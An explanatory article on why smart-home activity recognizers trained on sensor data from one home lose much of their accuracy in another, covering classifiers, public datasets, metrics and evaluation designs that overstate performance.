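# Why smart-home activity recognizers fail outside the homes they were trained in

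## How a smart home turns sensor events into activity labels

In research, a smart home is a dwelling with sensors in its rooms and a program, called an activity recognizer, that works out from their readings what the residents are doing. The recognizer attaches a label such as "cooking" or "sleeping" to each stretch of readings. Most labels name what medicine calls activities of daily living, such as eating, washing and dressing. These systems are usually built to help care for older people who live alone. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Cumin and colleagues, 2026) describes a health system that turned labels into cooking durations, meal times and counts of night-time bathroom visits, then used these figures to predict functional decline.

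These recognizers rely on ambient sensors, such as motion detectors, contacts on doors and cupboards, thermometers, and plugs that measure an appliance's power draw. The sensors sit at fixed points in the home and do not identify who triggered them. Residents find them less intrusive than cameras and do not have to wear them as they would a smartwatch. But each sensor event provides little data, only a time, a sensor's name and a value, usually ON or OFF.

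### One morning in Milan

CASAS, a project at Washington State University, has instrumented more than thirty homes and gives many of them the names of cities. In the home it calls Milan, CASAS fixed motion sensors to the ceilings and narrowed most of their lenses to a circle one metre across, so that a firing sensor marks a spot and not just a room. Bouchabou, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, print part of the log for the morning of 5 January 2010:

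| Time | Sensor | Value | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:25:45 | M004 | ON | reading begins |
| … | … | … | |
| 08:35:09 | M004 | ON | |
| 08:35:12 | M027 | ON | |
| 08:35:13 | M004 | OFF | reading ends |
| 08:35:18 | M027 | OFF | |
| 08:35:18 | M027 | ON | |
| 08:35:24 | M003 | ON | |
| 08:35:26 | M012 | ON | kitchen activity begins |
| … | … | … | |
| 08:45:24 | M012 | ON | kitchen activity ends |

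The original log lacks two of these marks, the end of the reading and the start of the kitchen activity, so Bouchabou and colleagues inferred where they belong. Such gaps are common in the benchmark data, and recognizers often learn from these incomplete annotations.

The recognizer first has to cut the stream into windows, each of which receives one label. Ideally it would cut where one activity changes to the next, but finding those points requires already knowing the activities. Many systems therefore use a fixed span, often 60 seconds. In Milan, the minute that starts at 08:35:00 then contains the end of the reading, the walk and the start of the kitchen activity. Other systems use a fixed number of events, typically 20 to 30, and give each window the label of its last event. *DomusFM* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 events and slides the window forward one event at a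 time. If such a window ends on M012 at 08:35:26, its correct label is "kitchen activity", but 26 of its 30 events date from the reading or earlier. Activities can change even faster than this. In a sample of CASAS data printed in *Smart home-assisted anomaly detection system for older adults*, the label changes from dressing to "Other_Activity" to personal hygiene in seven seconds and nine events.

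Next the recognizer reduces each window to a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The survey's baseline vector contains one count per sensor, the times of the first and last events, and the duration, so a home with 34 sensors yields 37 numbers. For the seven events from 08:35:09 to 08:35:26, the counts are 1 for M003, 2 for M004, 1 for M012, 3 for M027 and 0 for every other sensor, and the duration is 17 seconds. Refinements give less weight to older events, or to sensors that rarely fire together with the sensor that fired last.

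The choice of encoding matters as much as the choice of classifier. *Sensor Data for Human Activity Recognition* (Alves, Gairing and colleagues, 2020) used minute-by-minute data from three Dutch houses to compare the raw state of each sensor (on or off) with encodings that mark only a change of state, or only the sensor that changed last. The raw state gave the worst results with every algorithm tested. In two of the houses, a sensor changed state only about once every hour and a half, so most raw readings repeat those from the minute before.

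### Four ways to choose a label

The last step is classification. Four families of classifier recur throughout the literature, and all four learn from windows that somebody has already labeled.

Naive Bayes scores each activity by how common it is and how well it accounts for each sensor separately. For an activity *y* and features x₁ to x_N,

p(y, x) = p(y) × p(x₁ | y) × p(x₂ | y) × … × p(x_N | y),

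and the classifier picks the activity with the highest product. Training consists of counting: p(M012 | kitchen activity) is the share of kitchen windows in which M012 fired. The model is "naive" because it treats sensors as independent once the activity is given, so a fridge contact and the motion sensor above the fridge count as two separate pieces of evidence. It also ignores order. Whatever happened a minute ago has no bearing on the label now.

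A hidden Markov model adds that missing memory, one step deep. It needs two tables. The transition table holds the probability of each activity given the activity just before, and the emission table holds the probability of each sensor reading given the current activity. With invented numbers for a two-activity, two-sensor version of the Milan morning, at one step per minute:

| Current activity | Next: reading | Next: kitchen | M004 fires | M012 fires |
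|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Kitchen activity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose the resident was reading a minute ago and M012 now fires. Staying with "reading" scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and switching to "kitchen" scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so this single event doesn't change the label. (Naive Bayes, with the two activities equally common, would have switched immediately.) If M012 fires again in the following minute, the best sequence is "kitchen" for both minutes, which scores 0.08 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.051, against 0.008 for "reading" throughout. The second event therefore changes the earlier minute's label as well. A known weakness of this model is that its transition table makes an activity equally likely to end at every step, however long it has lasted, which is unrealistic for sleep or a shower. *Activity recognition using semi-Markov models on real world smart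 home datasets* (2010) addresses this by modeling duration explicitly.

A conditional random field looks much the same on paper but drops the attempt to model how sensors behave. It estimates the probability of the label sequence given the readings directly:

p(y | X) = (1 / Z(X)) × ∏ₜ exp( Σₗ λₗ fₗ(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, xₜ) ).

Each f is a small test, such as "the label is kitchen, the previous label was reading, and M012 fired", and training sets its weight λ. Z(X) scales the result so that the probabilities of all possible label sequences add up to one. Because the model doesn't estimate how likely the readings themselves are, overlapping sensors harm it less than they harm naive Bayes.

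Recurrent neural networks replace the tables with a vector of numbers, h, which they update at each step from its previous value and the new input: h(t) = φ(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b). Training adjusts the weight matrices W and U and the vector b, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The final layer computes a probability for each activity from h. In principle h can carry information across any number of steps, but plain recurrent networks lose it over long gaps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control what it stores and discards. DeepCASAS, the standard baseline in this field, is an LSTM that reads each window forwards and backwards. In studies covered by the survey by Bouchabou and colleagues, LSTMs outperformed hidden Markov models and naive Bayes, but did not significantly outperform decision trees or support vector machines, which are much simpler.

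### The public datasets

Nearly all results in the field are based on a few public recordings. Alves and colleagues give the figures below for the three van Kasteren houses. *The MARBLE dataset* (Arrotta, Bettini and Civitarese) gives those for MARBLE, and *MuRAL* (Chen, Cumin and colleagues, 2025) gives those for MuRAL.

| Dataset | Residents at a time | Sensors | Activity labels | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
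| CASAS, over 30 homes | one or more | 14–30 per home | 10–15 | 2–8 months per home |
| CASAS two-resident set | 2 | 37 | 15 | 26 sessions |
| van Kasteren House A | 1 | 14 | 10 | 25 days |
| van Kasteren House B | 1 | 23 | 13 | 14 days |
| van Kasteren House C | 1 | 21 | 16 | 19 days |
| Orange4Home | 1 | 236 | 20 | about 180 hours |
| MARBLE | 1, 2 or 4 | 16, plus smartwatches | 13 | about 12 hours |
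| MuRAL | 2 to 4 | 23 | 27 | 21 sessions of about an hour |

The CASAS range comes from the survey and is evidently too narrow, since CASAS's own two-resident dataset exceeds it. The survey also lists the van Kasteren residents as elderly, but they were 26, 28 and 57.

The larger difference between the datasets is whether they were recorded in homes or laboratories. CASAS and van Kasteren recorded people's daily lives. Orange4Home followed one person through four working weeks in an instrumented apartment, and *TRACE* (2026) counts 493 labeled activities in the dataset. MARBLE's twelve volunteers followed scripts in a laboratory, and their activities were short, with "cooking" lasting 82 seconds on average. MuRAL's volunteers improvised in assigned roles, such as spouses or roommates on a weekday evening, but they had to push each dining chair back into place so that its contact sensor would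 reset.

The labels also come from different sources. Van Kasteren's residents labeled their own activities by speaking into a Bluetooth headset, an outside annotator labeled the CASAS homes, and a single annotator labeled MuRAL from video. Anything that fits no named activity is labeled "Other", a class that typically makes up about half of a dataset. Even the real homes differ from ordinary houses, which, as Bouchabou and colleagues point out, do not have contact sensors on the kitchen cabinets.

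### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of windows that receive the correct label, so it depends mostly on the activities that fill most of the day. In a set of 100 windows, 60 might be sleeping, 35 cooking and 5 taking medicine. A recognizer that gets every sleeping and cooking window right but labels all five medicine windows "cooking" is 95 percent accurate.

The F1 score measures performance on one activity at a time. Precision is the share of windows labeled "cooking" that really were cooking, here 35 of 40. Recall is the share of cooking windows that the recognizer found, here all 35. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.93 for cooking, 1 for sleeping and 0 for medicine. Weighted F1 averages these scores in proportion to how often each activity occurs and gives 0.93. Macro F1 weights the three equally and gives 0.64. Only the macro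 score is low enough to reveal a serious problem, here the failure to recognize medicine, which is the activity a carer would most want to know about.

Real results show the same pattern. For House C, Alves and colleagues report a conditional random field with 90.7 percent accuracy but an average accuracy per activity of 46.8 percent. A semi-Markov model has lower overall accuracy (84.5 percent) but a higher average per activity (56.0 percent). The same reversal appears in Houses A and B, so which model is better depends on the metric. For uneven classes, the survey recommends both balanced accuracy, which treats all activities equally, and weighted F1. Balanced accuracy helps, but weighted F1, which Fiori and colleagues report, gives rare activities almost as little weight as plain accuracy does.

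### Source home and target home

A recognizer is trained on labeled data from a *source home* and must then work in a new *target home*. *Transfer Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (Dhekane and Plötz, 2024) defines a *domain* as a feature space together with a distribution P(X), which describes how often each feature vector occurs. It defines a *task* as a set of labels Y together with P(Y | X), the probability of each activity given the features. Two homes can differ in any of these four components.

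Homes with different sensors have different feature spaces. Under the baseline recipe, House A produces vectors of 17 numbers and House C produces vectors of 24, so a classifier built for A cannot accept input from C. Even with identical sensors, P(X) can still differ if one resident is out all day and another rarely leaves. The label sets also differ, with 10 activities in A and 16 in C. Differences in P(Y | X) are the hardest of the four to see. If one person eats at the kitchen table and another does paperwork there, identical events need different labels, but the unlabeled stream doesn't reveal the difference.

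Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source home to improve recognition in a target home. Domain adaptation is the case in which the labels stay the same but the sensor data differ. Dhekane and Plötz's strict definition also requires P(Y | X) to stay the same, which is seldom true of two households. The classifiers described above can't adapt to these differences on their own, because their parameters are tied to particular sensors in a particular home. *In-Home Activity Recognition* notes that probabilistic models fitted in the usual way need labeled data for every new site. Without it, a recognizer that scores around 90 percent in its training home can fall to half that in another.

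### What a label leaves out

An assistive home uses activity labels to decide what to do. *Activity Learning as a Foundation for Security Monitoring in Smart Homes* describes the CASAS design as a continuous cycle in which the home senses, identifies behavior, assesses the residents' well-being and acts. When the home acts, it uses the label as a proxy for what the person wants or is about to do, neither of which the sensors record.

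Additional sensor data can help distinguish between activities. Chen and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that presence in the kitchen does not separate cooking from washing dishes, whereas a rise in the stove's power draw points to cooking. Other ambiguities take time to resolve. When the front door opens, "left the house" is a reasonable label, but the resident may only be talking to somebody on the doorstep. Bouchabou and colleagues suggest waiting for the next few events, which improves accuracy but is no use in an emergency such as a fall. Neither more data nor waiting shows why the resident is doing something. A resident correctly labeled as "cooking" may be hungry, may be expecting guests, or may have forgotten eating lunch an hour ago, which is what a dementia service would be looking for.

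The training data have the same limit. MARBLE's volunteers "took medicines" because they were following a script. MuRAL has a label for taking a shower, but its volunteers only simulated showering, for privacy and hygiene. A recognizer trained on such recordings can learn the pattern of sensor events produced by walking to the medicine cabinet and opening it. A care system that logs the resulting label as a dose taken is assuming that the person swallowed the medicine.

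## How far accuracy falls in a new home, and how test design hid it

Diane Cook of the CASAS project measured the drop in 2010, in *Learning Setting-Generalized Activity Models for Smart Spaces*. She tested three classifiers on eleven CASAS datasets in two ways. In one test, the training and test data came from the same dataset. In the other, she trained the classifiers on ten datasets and tested them on the eleventh. A sensor name such as M012 refers to a different spot in every home, so she first renamed each sensor after its room so that motion events in different kitchens would look the same.

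| Dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch1 | 92.9% | 67.8% |
| Milan | 77.4% | 53.4% |
| Kyoto2 | 66.2% | 33.2% |

Accuracy on the left-out dataset averaged about 48 percent across all eleven datasets. It fell by roughly 25 points each on Bosch1 and Milan, and by half on Kyoto2. These are old results from simple classifiers, but the test was easier than a real installation in one respect, because Cook had already matched the sensors room by room.

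The test was also easier because its eleven datasets came from only seven homes. When Cook left out one of the Kyoto datasets, other recordings from the same home stayed in the training data. An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several classifiers, reached 100 percent accuracy on two of the Kyoto datasets. The shared home may explain those scores, but it did not guarantee high accuracy. Accuracy on Kyoto2 fell to 33.2 percent even though its training data also included other Kyoto recordings. Either way, the two perfect scores don't show how accurate the ensemble would be in an unfamiliar home.

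### DeepCASAS in four homes

Neural networks did not close the gap. In *Layout Agnostic Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2024), Thukral, Dhekane and colleagues trained DeepCASAS in each of four CASAS homes and tested it in all four, as a baseline for their own method, which turns sensor events into sentences. The table gives DeepCASAS's accuracy in percent.

| Trained in | Tested in Aruba | Tested in Milan | Tested in Cairo | Tested in Kyoto7 |
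|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba | **96.5** | 50.5 | 50.9 | 34.6 |
| Milan | 37.4 | **89.3** | 34.6 | 39.2 |
| Cairo | 65.9 | 68.9 | **85.9** | 53.8 |
| Kyoto7 | 39.6 | 62.6 | 49.2 | **73.4** |

The within-home results, in bold, average 86 percent, and the twelve cross-home results average 49 percent. The cross-home figure is almost exactly Cook's average, although the datasets and labels differ and DeepCASAS lacked the benefit of sensors renamed by room. It encodes each sensor reading as an arbitrary integer that doesn't indicate the sensor's location.

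After training in Milan, DeepCASAS labeled only 37.4 percent of Aruba's data correctly, though these two homes ought to be the easiest pair. Each has one resident, a single story and the same three kinds of sensor, and their datasets are the two largest of the four. A program that ignored the sensors and labeled everything "Other" would be right about half the time in Aruba, since 6,354 of the 12,831 data points that Thukral and colleagues list for that home are "Other". When DeepCASAS was trained in Aruba and tested in Milan, it scored 50.5 percent, while labeling everything "Other" would have scored about 46 percent.

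The bold and plain figures are not strictly comparable, because the label sets differ. For tests within a home, Thukral and colleagues used a common list of up to twelve labels. For tests between homes, they used only the labels both homes share, and Cairo and Kyoto7 share just four: sleep, work, going from bed to the toilet, and "Other". Choosing among four labels is usually easier than choosing among twelve, so the mismatch probably makes the drop look smaller than it is. The mismatch may also be why Cairo appears to be such a good source home. In the Cairo data for the Kyoto7 test, 748 of 936 data points are "Other", and a network trained on them can be right often by answering "Other" most of the time.

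Weighted F1 falls further than accuracy. In the Aruba home, the network's weighted F1 is 96.5 when it is trained on data from that home and 28.6 when it is trained on data from the Milan home.

### What each kind of test holds out

The within-home figures in both studies would have looked reassuring on their own, and for years most papers reported only within-home figures. How reassuring they should be depends on how the researchers split training data from test data. Four designs are common, listed here from weakest to strictest.

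| Design | Held out for testing | Still shared with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled windows | Windows picked at random | Home, residents, days, often the same minutes |
| Leave-one-day-out | One whole day | Home, residents, the days before and after |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | One whole recording | Sometimes the home and its sensors |
| Leave-one-home-out | Every recording from one home | Often the research project, with its sensor kit and labeling habits |

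Only the last design always measures how well the recognizer works in a home that contributed no training data, which is what a buyer would want to know.

### Neighboring windows on both sides of the split

Researchers who shuffle windows usually test with k-fold cross-validation. They split the windows into k groups, train on all but one group, test on the remaining one, and repeat until every group has been the test set. The method suits data whose items are independent, but windows from a sensor stream are not, because a window at 9:00 looks much like the one at 9:01.

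Logan, Healey and colleagues (2007) ran a test of this kind and a stricter one on the same data in *A Long-Term Evaluation of Sensing Modalities for Activity Recognition*. A married couple lived for ten weeks in the PlaceLab, a condominium with more than 900 sensor inputs, including cabinet switches, current and water meters, motion detectors and radio-frequency (RFID) tags on household objects. A student from outside the research team used mainly video to label 104 hours of the husband's activities, spread over 15 days. The researchers divided the data into 30-second windows that started every 15 seconds. For each activity, they trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests on sensor values, to separate that activity from everything else.

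The first test set consisted of every tenth window. If a test window came from the middle of a long spell at the computer, the windows just before and after it were both in the training set. Consecutive windows overlapped by half, so those two neighbors together contained the whole test window. The trees were therefore classifying largely data they had already trained on.

The scores were excellent for every type of sensor except the RFID tags, with an average area under the ROC curve close to or above 0.9. This area is the probability that a classifier ranks a random window with the activity above a random window without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the trees were deep, and trees from different folds relied on largely different sensors. If they had captured stable features of the activities, they should have used many of the same sensors. Logan and colleagues concluded that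 the trees were overfitted. In their example, two appliances with sensors stand side by side, and the model comes to depend on both sensors firing together, so it fails as soon as somebody moves one of the appliances.

Logan and colleagues then held out one full day at a time. With all sensors combined, the area under the curve for eating was 0.587, little better than chance. Dishwashing still reached 0.937 with motion-based sensors alone. For nearly every activity, these sensors did better alone than combined with all the others, which the shuffled test had not shown. Logan and colleagues attributed this to having too little data to learn what the other sensors contribute.

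Research on activity recognition in general has found the same bias. In *Let's (not) stick together*, Hammerla and Plötz (2015) developed a form of cross-validation that removes the dependence between adjacent segments and compared it with random cross-validation on two datasets. With the new method, scores dropped significantly across a variety of features and classifiers, most of all for long, repetitive activities. In a home, these would include sleeping and watching television, which fill much of the day. Hammerla and Plötz also challenge the common assumption that a recognizer's score on people it trained on is a ceiling for its score on new people, because random cross-validation does not produce a valid ceiling.

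Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019) measured the effect in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* by comparing shuffled folds with folds that keep all of a person's data together. Shuffling raised scores by about 10 percent, and by 16 percent when the windows overlapped. The overlap raised scores without improving recognition. Because their data are grouped by person and not by home, the exact percentages may not carry over to smart homes, but the PlaceLab data show that the mechanism does.

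Smart-home papers still use designs that are open to this problem. Thukral and colleagues shuffled their windows and split them into three folds, each with the same mix of activities. For two versions of their method, they also had GPT-4 write three different sentences for each sensor event, which they used to make three paraphrased copies of every window. They describe shuffling these copies and then splitting them into folds, without keeping copies of the same window together, so a network could train on one paraphrase of a window and be tested on another.

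Training uses two of the three folds, minus a fifth of that data held out for validation, so each copy has a 2/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53 chance of landing in the training data. Each test window has two sibling copies. If the shuffle treated all copies as unrelated, the chance that at least one sibling was in the training data is 1 − 0.47² ≈ 0.78. Part of the 2.7 points of within-home accuracy that Thukral and colleagues attribute to the paraphrases may therefore be leakage. This problem does not affect their tests in other homes, where no data from the target home entered training, or the DeepCASAS scores above, since DeepCASAS does not use text.

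Sliding windows can leak even more. Fiori and colleagues tested their pretrained network DomusFM on 30-event windows, each sharing 29 events with the next. For training, they randomly sampled as little as 5 percent of the labeled windows from the target home, and they scored the result with five-fold cross-validation. If the folds also came from shuffled windows, each window would have a 4 percent chance of being in the training set (0.8 × 0.05). Every test window has 20 neighbors that share at least 20 of its 30 events, so the chance that at least one of them is in the training set would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent. At the study's largest training share, 30 percent, it would be more than 99 percent. Even a small labeled sample can therefore contain near-copies of most test windows. Folds made of unbroken stretches of time would remove nearly all of this overlap.

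In their survey, Bouchabou and colleagues warn against k-fold tests on overlapping windows for this reason, but they accept such tests when each window contains one complete activity, because they regard those windows as independent. That seems too lenient, since two activities from the same morning share the weather, the resident's state of health and any chair that is out of place. They also report that the Milan log contains duplicated events and even duplicated days, with identical times, sensors and labels. Unless someone removes the duplicates first, a shuffled split can put part of the log in the training set and its exact copy in the test set.

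### Holding out whole days

Leave-one-day-out tests remove the near-copies and show whether a recognizer can cope with another day in the same household. In the PlaceLab results, infrared motion detectors did well on activities that the husband nearly always performed in one place, such as watching television on the couch, washing dishes at the sink and using the computer in the study. They failed on eating, reading and using the phone, which had no fixed place. A recognizer can therefore score well on such a test by learning where one man does things, which still helps the next day but not in a different apartment.

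These tests also treat days as interchangeable, as Bouchabou and colleagues point out, so they ignore any link between one day and the next. Most of them train on days that came after the test day. *OrganicHAR* (2026), which combined ambient sensors with a wearable motion sensor, reports holding out one recording session at a time and training on all the others, "including future ones". Accuracy was 95 percent in the best home and 85 percent in the second best, from about 11 hours of data across all homes. A newly installed system has no later recordings to train on, so these figures reflect how consistent each household was over the study, not how the recognizer would have performed in its first days.

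Splitting the recording by date avoids this. For example, the researcher trains on the first 70 percent and tests on the rest. But the resident's habits may change in between, and the score then reflects both the quality of the recognizer and the size of the change. Aminikhanghahi and Cook proposed a compromise, which Bouchabou and colleagues describe. The researcher trains on four consecutive days, tests on the next two, then moves the start forward by one day and repeats. Every day of the week appears in the test set, and training data always precede test data. But the test begins the day after training ends, so the result gives little evidence of how well a recognizer works after half a year.

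### Holding out a dataset or a home

A leave-one-dataset-out test does not always test a recognizer in a new home, as Cook's Kyoto datasets show. Fiori and colleagues later used the term differently. They hold out each of seven datasets in turn, but only while they pretrain their network on the other six without labels. They then adapt the network with labeled windows from the held-out home and test it on other windows from that home. This design measures how few labels a pretrained network needs. It cannot show how the network performs in a home with no labeled data, although they describe the evaluation as evidence of generalization to completely unseen environments.

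The twelve transfers in the DeepCASAS table are stricter, because the four datasets come from four different homes and no data from the target home entered training. *TRACE* goes further by testing outside the benchmark datasets. Its researchers took a recognizer trained on Milan and ran it in a studio apartment that they had fitted with 24 sensors. Participants followed their usual habits for a day and kept activity diaries, and the researchers used the diary labels only for scoring. This comes close to what an installer would face, but the dataset is small and comes from a single apartment in a research facility.

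Tests across homes generally include too few homes. Each home counts as only one observation of how a recognizer will do in a new home, so a result based on thousands of windows can look more precise than it is. Thukral and colleagues report that a network trained in Aruba was 50.5 percent accurate in Milan, plus or minus 0.75, but that margin covers only the variation among three folds in the same pair of homes. Across target homes, the Aruba network's accuracy ranged from 34.6 to 50.9 percent. A fifth home could easily fall outside that range, and four homes are too few to say how likely this is.

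### Windows cut where the activity begins

These designs determine which windows go into the test. How the researchers cut the windows matters just as much, because a cut that makes activities easier to recognize can inflate accuracy even under a strict design.

Most published tests cut the sensor stream where an annotator marked the start and end of an activity. *LastAct* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a pure window and contrasts it with the windows a live system has to classify. A pure window holds the first *w* events of a labeled activity, padded with zeros if the activity has fewer. Each performance of an activity yields one window, which contains only events from that performance.

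This makes recognition easier in several ways. The recognizer never has to find the boundary, which is often the hardest part. Every window starts at the same stage of the activity, so the opening events, such as walking up to the stove, always appear in the same position. The zeros also show how many events the activity contained. If a 100-event window has 6 events and 94 zeros, the activity ended after 6 events, so it could be leaving home but not cooking dinner. A live system can't know that count until the activity ends.

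Liu and colleagues measure how far a window departs from this ideal by its purity, the share of its events that belong to the activity under way at the last event:

ρ = (number of events with the same label as the last event) / w.

On the Milan morning, the 30-event window that ends on M012 contains only one event from the kitchen activity, so its purity is 1/30, or about 3 percent, and a test on pure windows would exclude it.

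Liu and colleagues test recognizers on mixed windows with a chosen purity *p*. Each window of *w* events ends with the first *p* × *w* events of an activity, and the rest are the events that came just before it. With *w* = 100 and *p* = 0.2, the window contains 80 events from whatever the resident was doing earlier and 20 from the activity the recognizer should name. Their system first detects whether a window is mixed, then estimates where the last activity began. On four public datasets, it matches or beats other methods on pure windows, but its large gains in macro F1 come on mixed ones. This suggests that tests on pure windows had understated both the difficulty of the task and the differences between recognizers.

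Even these mixed windows are easier to classify than a live stream. The researchers use the annotator's marks to place them, and the test excludes any window that ends while the resident is doing something unlabeled, so the correct answer is always a named activity.

The DeepCASAS figures depend on the same kind of preparation. Thukral and colleagues cut their data into windows of 100 sensor events per activity, for both the source and target homes. Cutting windows by activity raises both figures in the fall from 96.5 to 37.4 percent in Aruba. Shuffling raises only the first, because the Milan-trained network had no Aruba windows in its training data. A fair test on a continuous stream would therefore lower the first figure and probably the second, but these data cannot show whether the gap between them would widen or narrow. They do show that accuracy in a new home was around 50 percent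 under favorable conditions.

### Dropping "Other" and averaging away rare activities

Researchers also choose whether to include the "Other" class. Fiori and colleagues keep it in training and testing, but note that most published work leaves it out. Omitting it can greatly inflate accuracy. Suppose that half of the stream is "Other", and that a recognizer without that label gets 90 percent of the named activities right. In a live home it would also have to label the "Other" half, always wrongly, so its accuracy over the whole day would be 45 percent. Bouchabou and colleagues cite a study by Yala and colleagues that compared results with and without "Other" on real data and found a strong effect on the final scores. Some researchers remove "Other" from the training data but keep it in the test data, so that the score at least reflects the recognizer's false alarms.

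Keeping the "Other" class only partly solves the problem, because it can also inflate a recognizer's score. If half of the data is "Other", a network can score respectably by choosing that label whenever the evidence is weak. The program that labels all of Aruba "Other" is the extreme case. Besides the overall score, readers need to know the share of "Other" in the test data and the score on the remaining activities.

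Merging labels also raises scores, but less obviously. To compare homes with different label lists, researchers often combine preparing breakfast, lunch and dinner into one activity. Bouchabou and colleagues consider this more realistic than deleting rare activities or discarding examples of common ones, but it removes distinctions that a carer might want. For the two-resident homes, Thukral and colleagues use a common list that also merges "R1 Work" and "R2 Work" into "Work", so the recognizer no longer has to determine which resident is working.

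Errors on rare activities barely lower weighted F1, which Thukral and colleagues also report. Of the 4,253 data points in Milan, 60 are for medication. A recognizer that labeled all 60 as "Other" and got everything else right would still score about 98 percent.

Plain accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events. Dishwashing took up 11 minutes of the 104 hours in the PlaceLab data, so a program that always outputs "not dishwashing" is more than 99 percent accurate. On one test day, Logan and colleagues could set their trained classifier to catch every instance of dishwashing, but it then gave false alarms in 10 percent of the other windows. It was 90 percent accurate at that setting, so it would rank below the program that never detects dishwashing.

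## What changes when the floor plan, the sensors and the resident change

Transferring DeepCASAS between the Aruba and Milan homes reduced its accuracy by 39 points in one direction and 59 in the other. Apart from family visits to Aruba, the sensors in each home recorded only one person's movements, so the loss must come from differences in the sensors, the rooms, the residents' habits or the labels.

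These causes change different parts of the data. In *covariate shift*, some readings become more or less frequent, but each reading still indicates the same activities with the same probabilities. In *label shift*, the resident spends more or less time on each activity, but each activity still produces the same readings. The relation between readings and activities can also change, so that cooking produces different readings or a reading that used to indicate cooking now indicates something else. A new home usually brings several of these changes at once.

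### Sensor names and sensor sets

A recognizer that takes sensor names as input learns facts that hold in only one building. Thukral and colleagues list where some of the sensors sit in three CASAS homes:

| Sensor | Aruba | Milan | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| M012 | Living room | Between dining room and kitchen | Kitchen |
| M013 | Between dining area and living room | Bathroom, near the sink | Living room, near the couch |
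| D002 | Between kitchen and back door | Coat cabinet by the front door | No door sensors |

A network trained in the Milan home may treat sensor M012 as evidence of kitchen activity, but in the Aruba home, somebody in the living room triggers M012. The relation between input and label changes because of how the sensors are named, and it would change even if the rooms and the resident's habits were identical. An installer can fix this by replacing each sensor's name with the name of its room.

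Renaming the sensors doesn't make the sensor sets equal, however. In *Heterogeneous Transfer Learning for Activity Recognition using Heuristic Search Techniques*, Feuz and Cook used data from 18 single-resident apartments in an assisted-care facility. All had motion and door sensors, but the number of sensors per apartment ranged from 17 to 39. One of their examples is a hallway with several narrow-view motion sensors in one apartment and a single wide-view sensor in another. Walking past four narrow sensors produces eight ON and OFF events, while walking past the wide one produces two. The same behavior therefore produces different counts in the feature vector, and a 30-event window covers less time in the apartment with more sensors.

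According to Liu and colleagues, the median activity in the benchmark homes lasts 55 sensor events in Milan and 270 in Kyoto7, which has denser sensors and two residents. A 100-event window can therefore hold a whole typical activity in Milan but little more than a third of one in Kyoto7.

Extra events cause only covariate shift as long as the readings still separate the activities equally well. A missing type of sensor can do more damage. Cairo has only motion and temperature sensors, whereas Kyoto7 also has sensors on doors, light switches, household items, the burner and the water supply. A recognizer that learned in Kyoto7 to identify cooking by the burner won't get that reading in Cairo, however the sensors are renamed. Bouchabou and colleagues note that the field has no method for deciding how many sensors a home needs for a given list of activities, so these differences partly reflect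 each research team's choices.

### Rooms with different uses

The floor plan affects which activities a sensor can distinguish, even when the installer has matched every room correctly. Aruba has a separate office, so motion there is good evidence of work. Milan has a combined workspace and TV room, where motion could mean desk work or watching television. The Milan data include 54 points for desk activity and 114 for watching television. A recognizer trained in Aruba that treats this room as an office would probably label much of the television watching as work.

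Bouchabou and colleagues write that sensor coverage overlaps and event sequences are noisier in a small apartment, while a resident of a larger house may do the same activity in several rooms. Both problems change how sensor readings relate to activities, and a list that matches sensors by room can't correct for either.

### Habits and hours

Residents also divide their time differently, so activities occur in different proportions from home to home, which is called label shift. Feuz and Cook give the example of one home where the residents sleep half the day and another where they sleep six hours. The Aruba data contain 2,919 data points for relaxing and 1,606 for cooking. In Milan, cooking is more common, with 554 data points against 428 for relaxing, counting reading and watching television as relaxing. A classifier trained in Aruba will therefore predict relaxing too often in Milan when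 the sensor evidence is ambiguous.

The time of day matters too, because many recognizers use it as a feature. The review *Machine Learning Techniques for Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sakurai and colleagues, 2024) treats differences between people separately from differences in layout and sensor type. Its example is that some people make coffee in the morning and others in the evening. If the first resident went into the kitchen after eight in the evening only to wash up, a recognizer can learn that motion there at that hour means washing up. It will then mislabel a second resident's evening coffee-making as washing up, even if both residents make coffee equally often.

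Most CASAS volunteers are elderly, as Bouchabou and colleagues point out, so a recognizer trained on their routines may work especially badly for a younger resident.

### Labels that mean different things

Annotators also divide the day differently. Many of Milan's labels name places, such as "Kitchen Activity", "Guest Bathroom" and "Dining Room Activity", while Aruba's mostly name what the resident is doing, such as "Meal Preparation", "Eating" and "Relax". For their common list of labels, Thukral and colleagues merged Milan's "Read" and "Watch TV" into "Relax", the only comparable label in Aruba.

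That merger loses detail but is reasonably consistent. Other translations give similar behavior different labels:

| What the resident does | In one home | In another home |
|---|---|---|
| Washes dishes | Aruba: "Wash Dishes" becomes "Work" | Milan: probably "Kitchen Activity", which becomes "Cook" |
| Eats in the kitchen | Aruba: "Eating" becomes "Eat" | Milan: probably "Kitchen Activity", which becomes "Cook" |
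| Studies at a desk | Milan: probably "Desk Activity", which becomes "Work" | Kyoto7: "Study" becomes "Other" |

The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the label names, but the counts support the one about eating. Milan has 22 data points for "Dining Room Activity", the only label that Thukral and colleagues translate as "Eat". CASAS recordings last at least two months, and a resident would eat far more than 22 times in that period, so most of the meals must have another label or have taken place outside the home.

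Even "Other" covers different activities in different homes. In Cairo it includes waking up, which triggers much the same sensors as going from bed to the toilet. In Kyoto7 it includes studying and washing the bathtub, which happen elsewhere in the home. Thukral and colleagues cite this difference as one reason their method transfers poorly from Cairo to Kyoto7.

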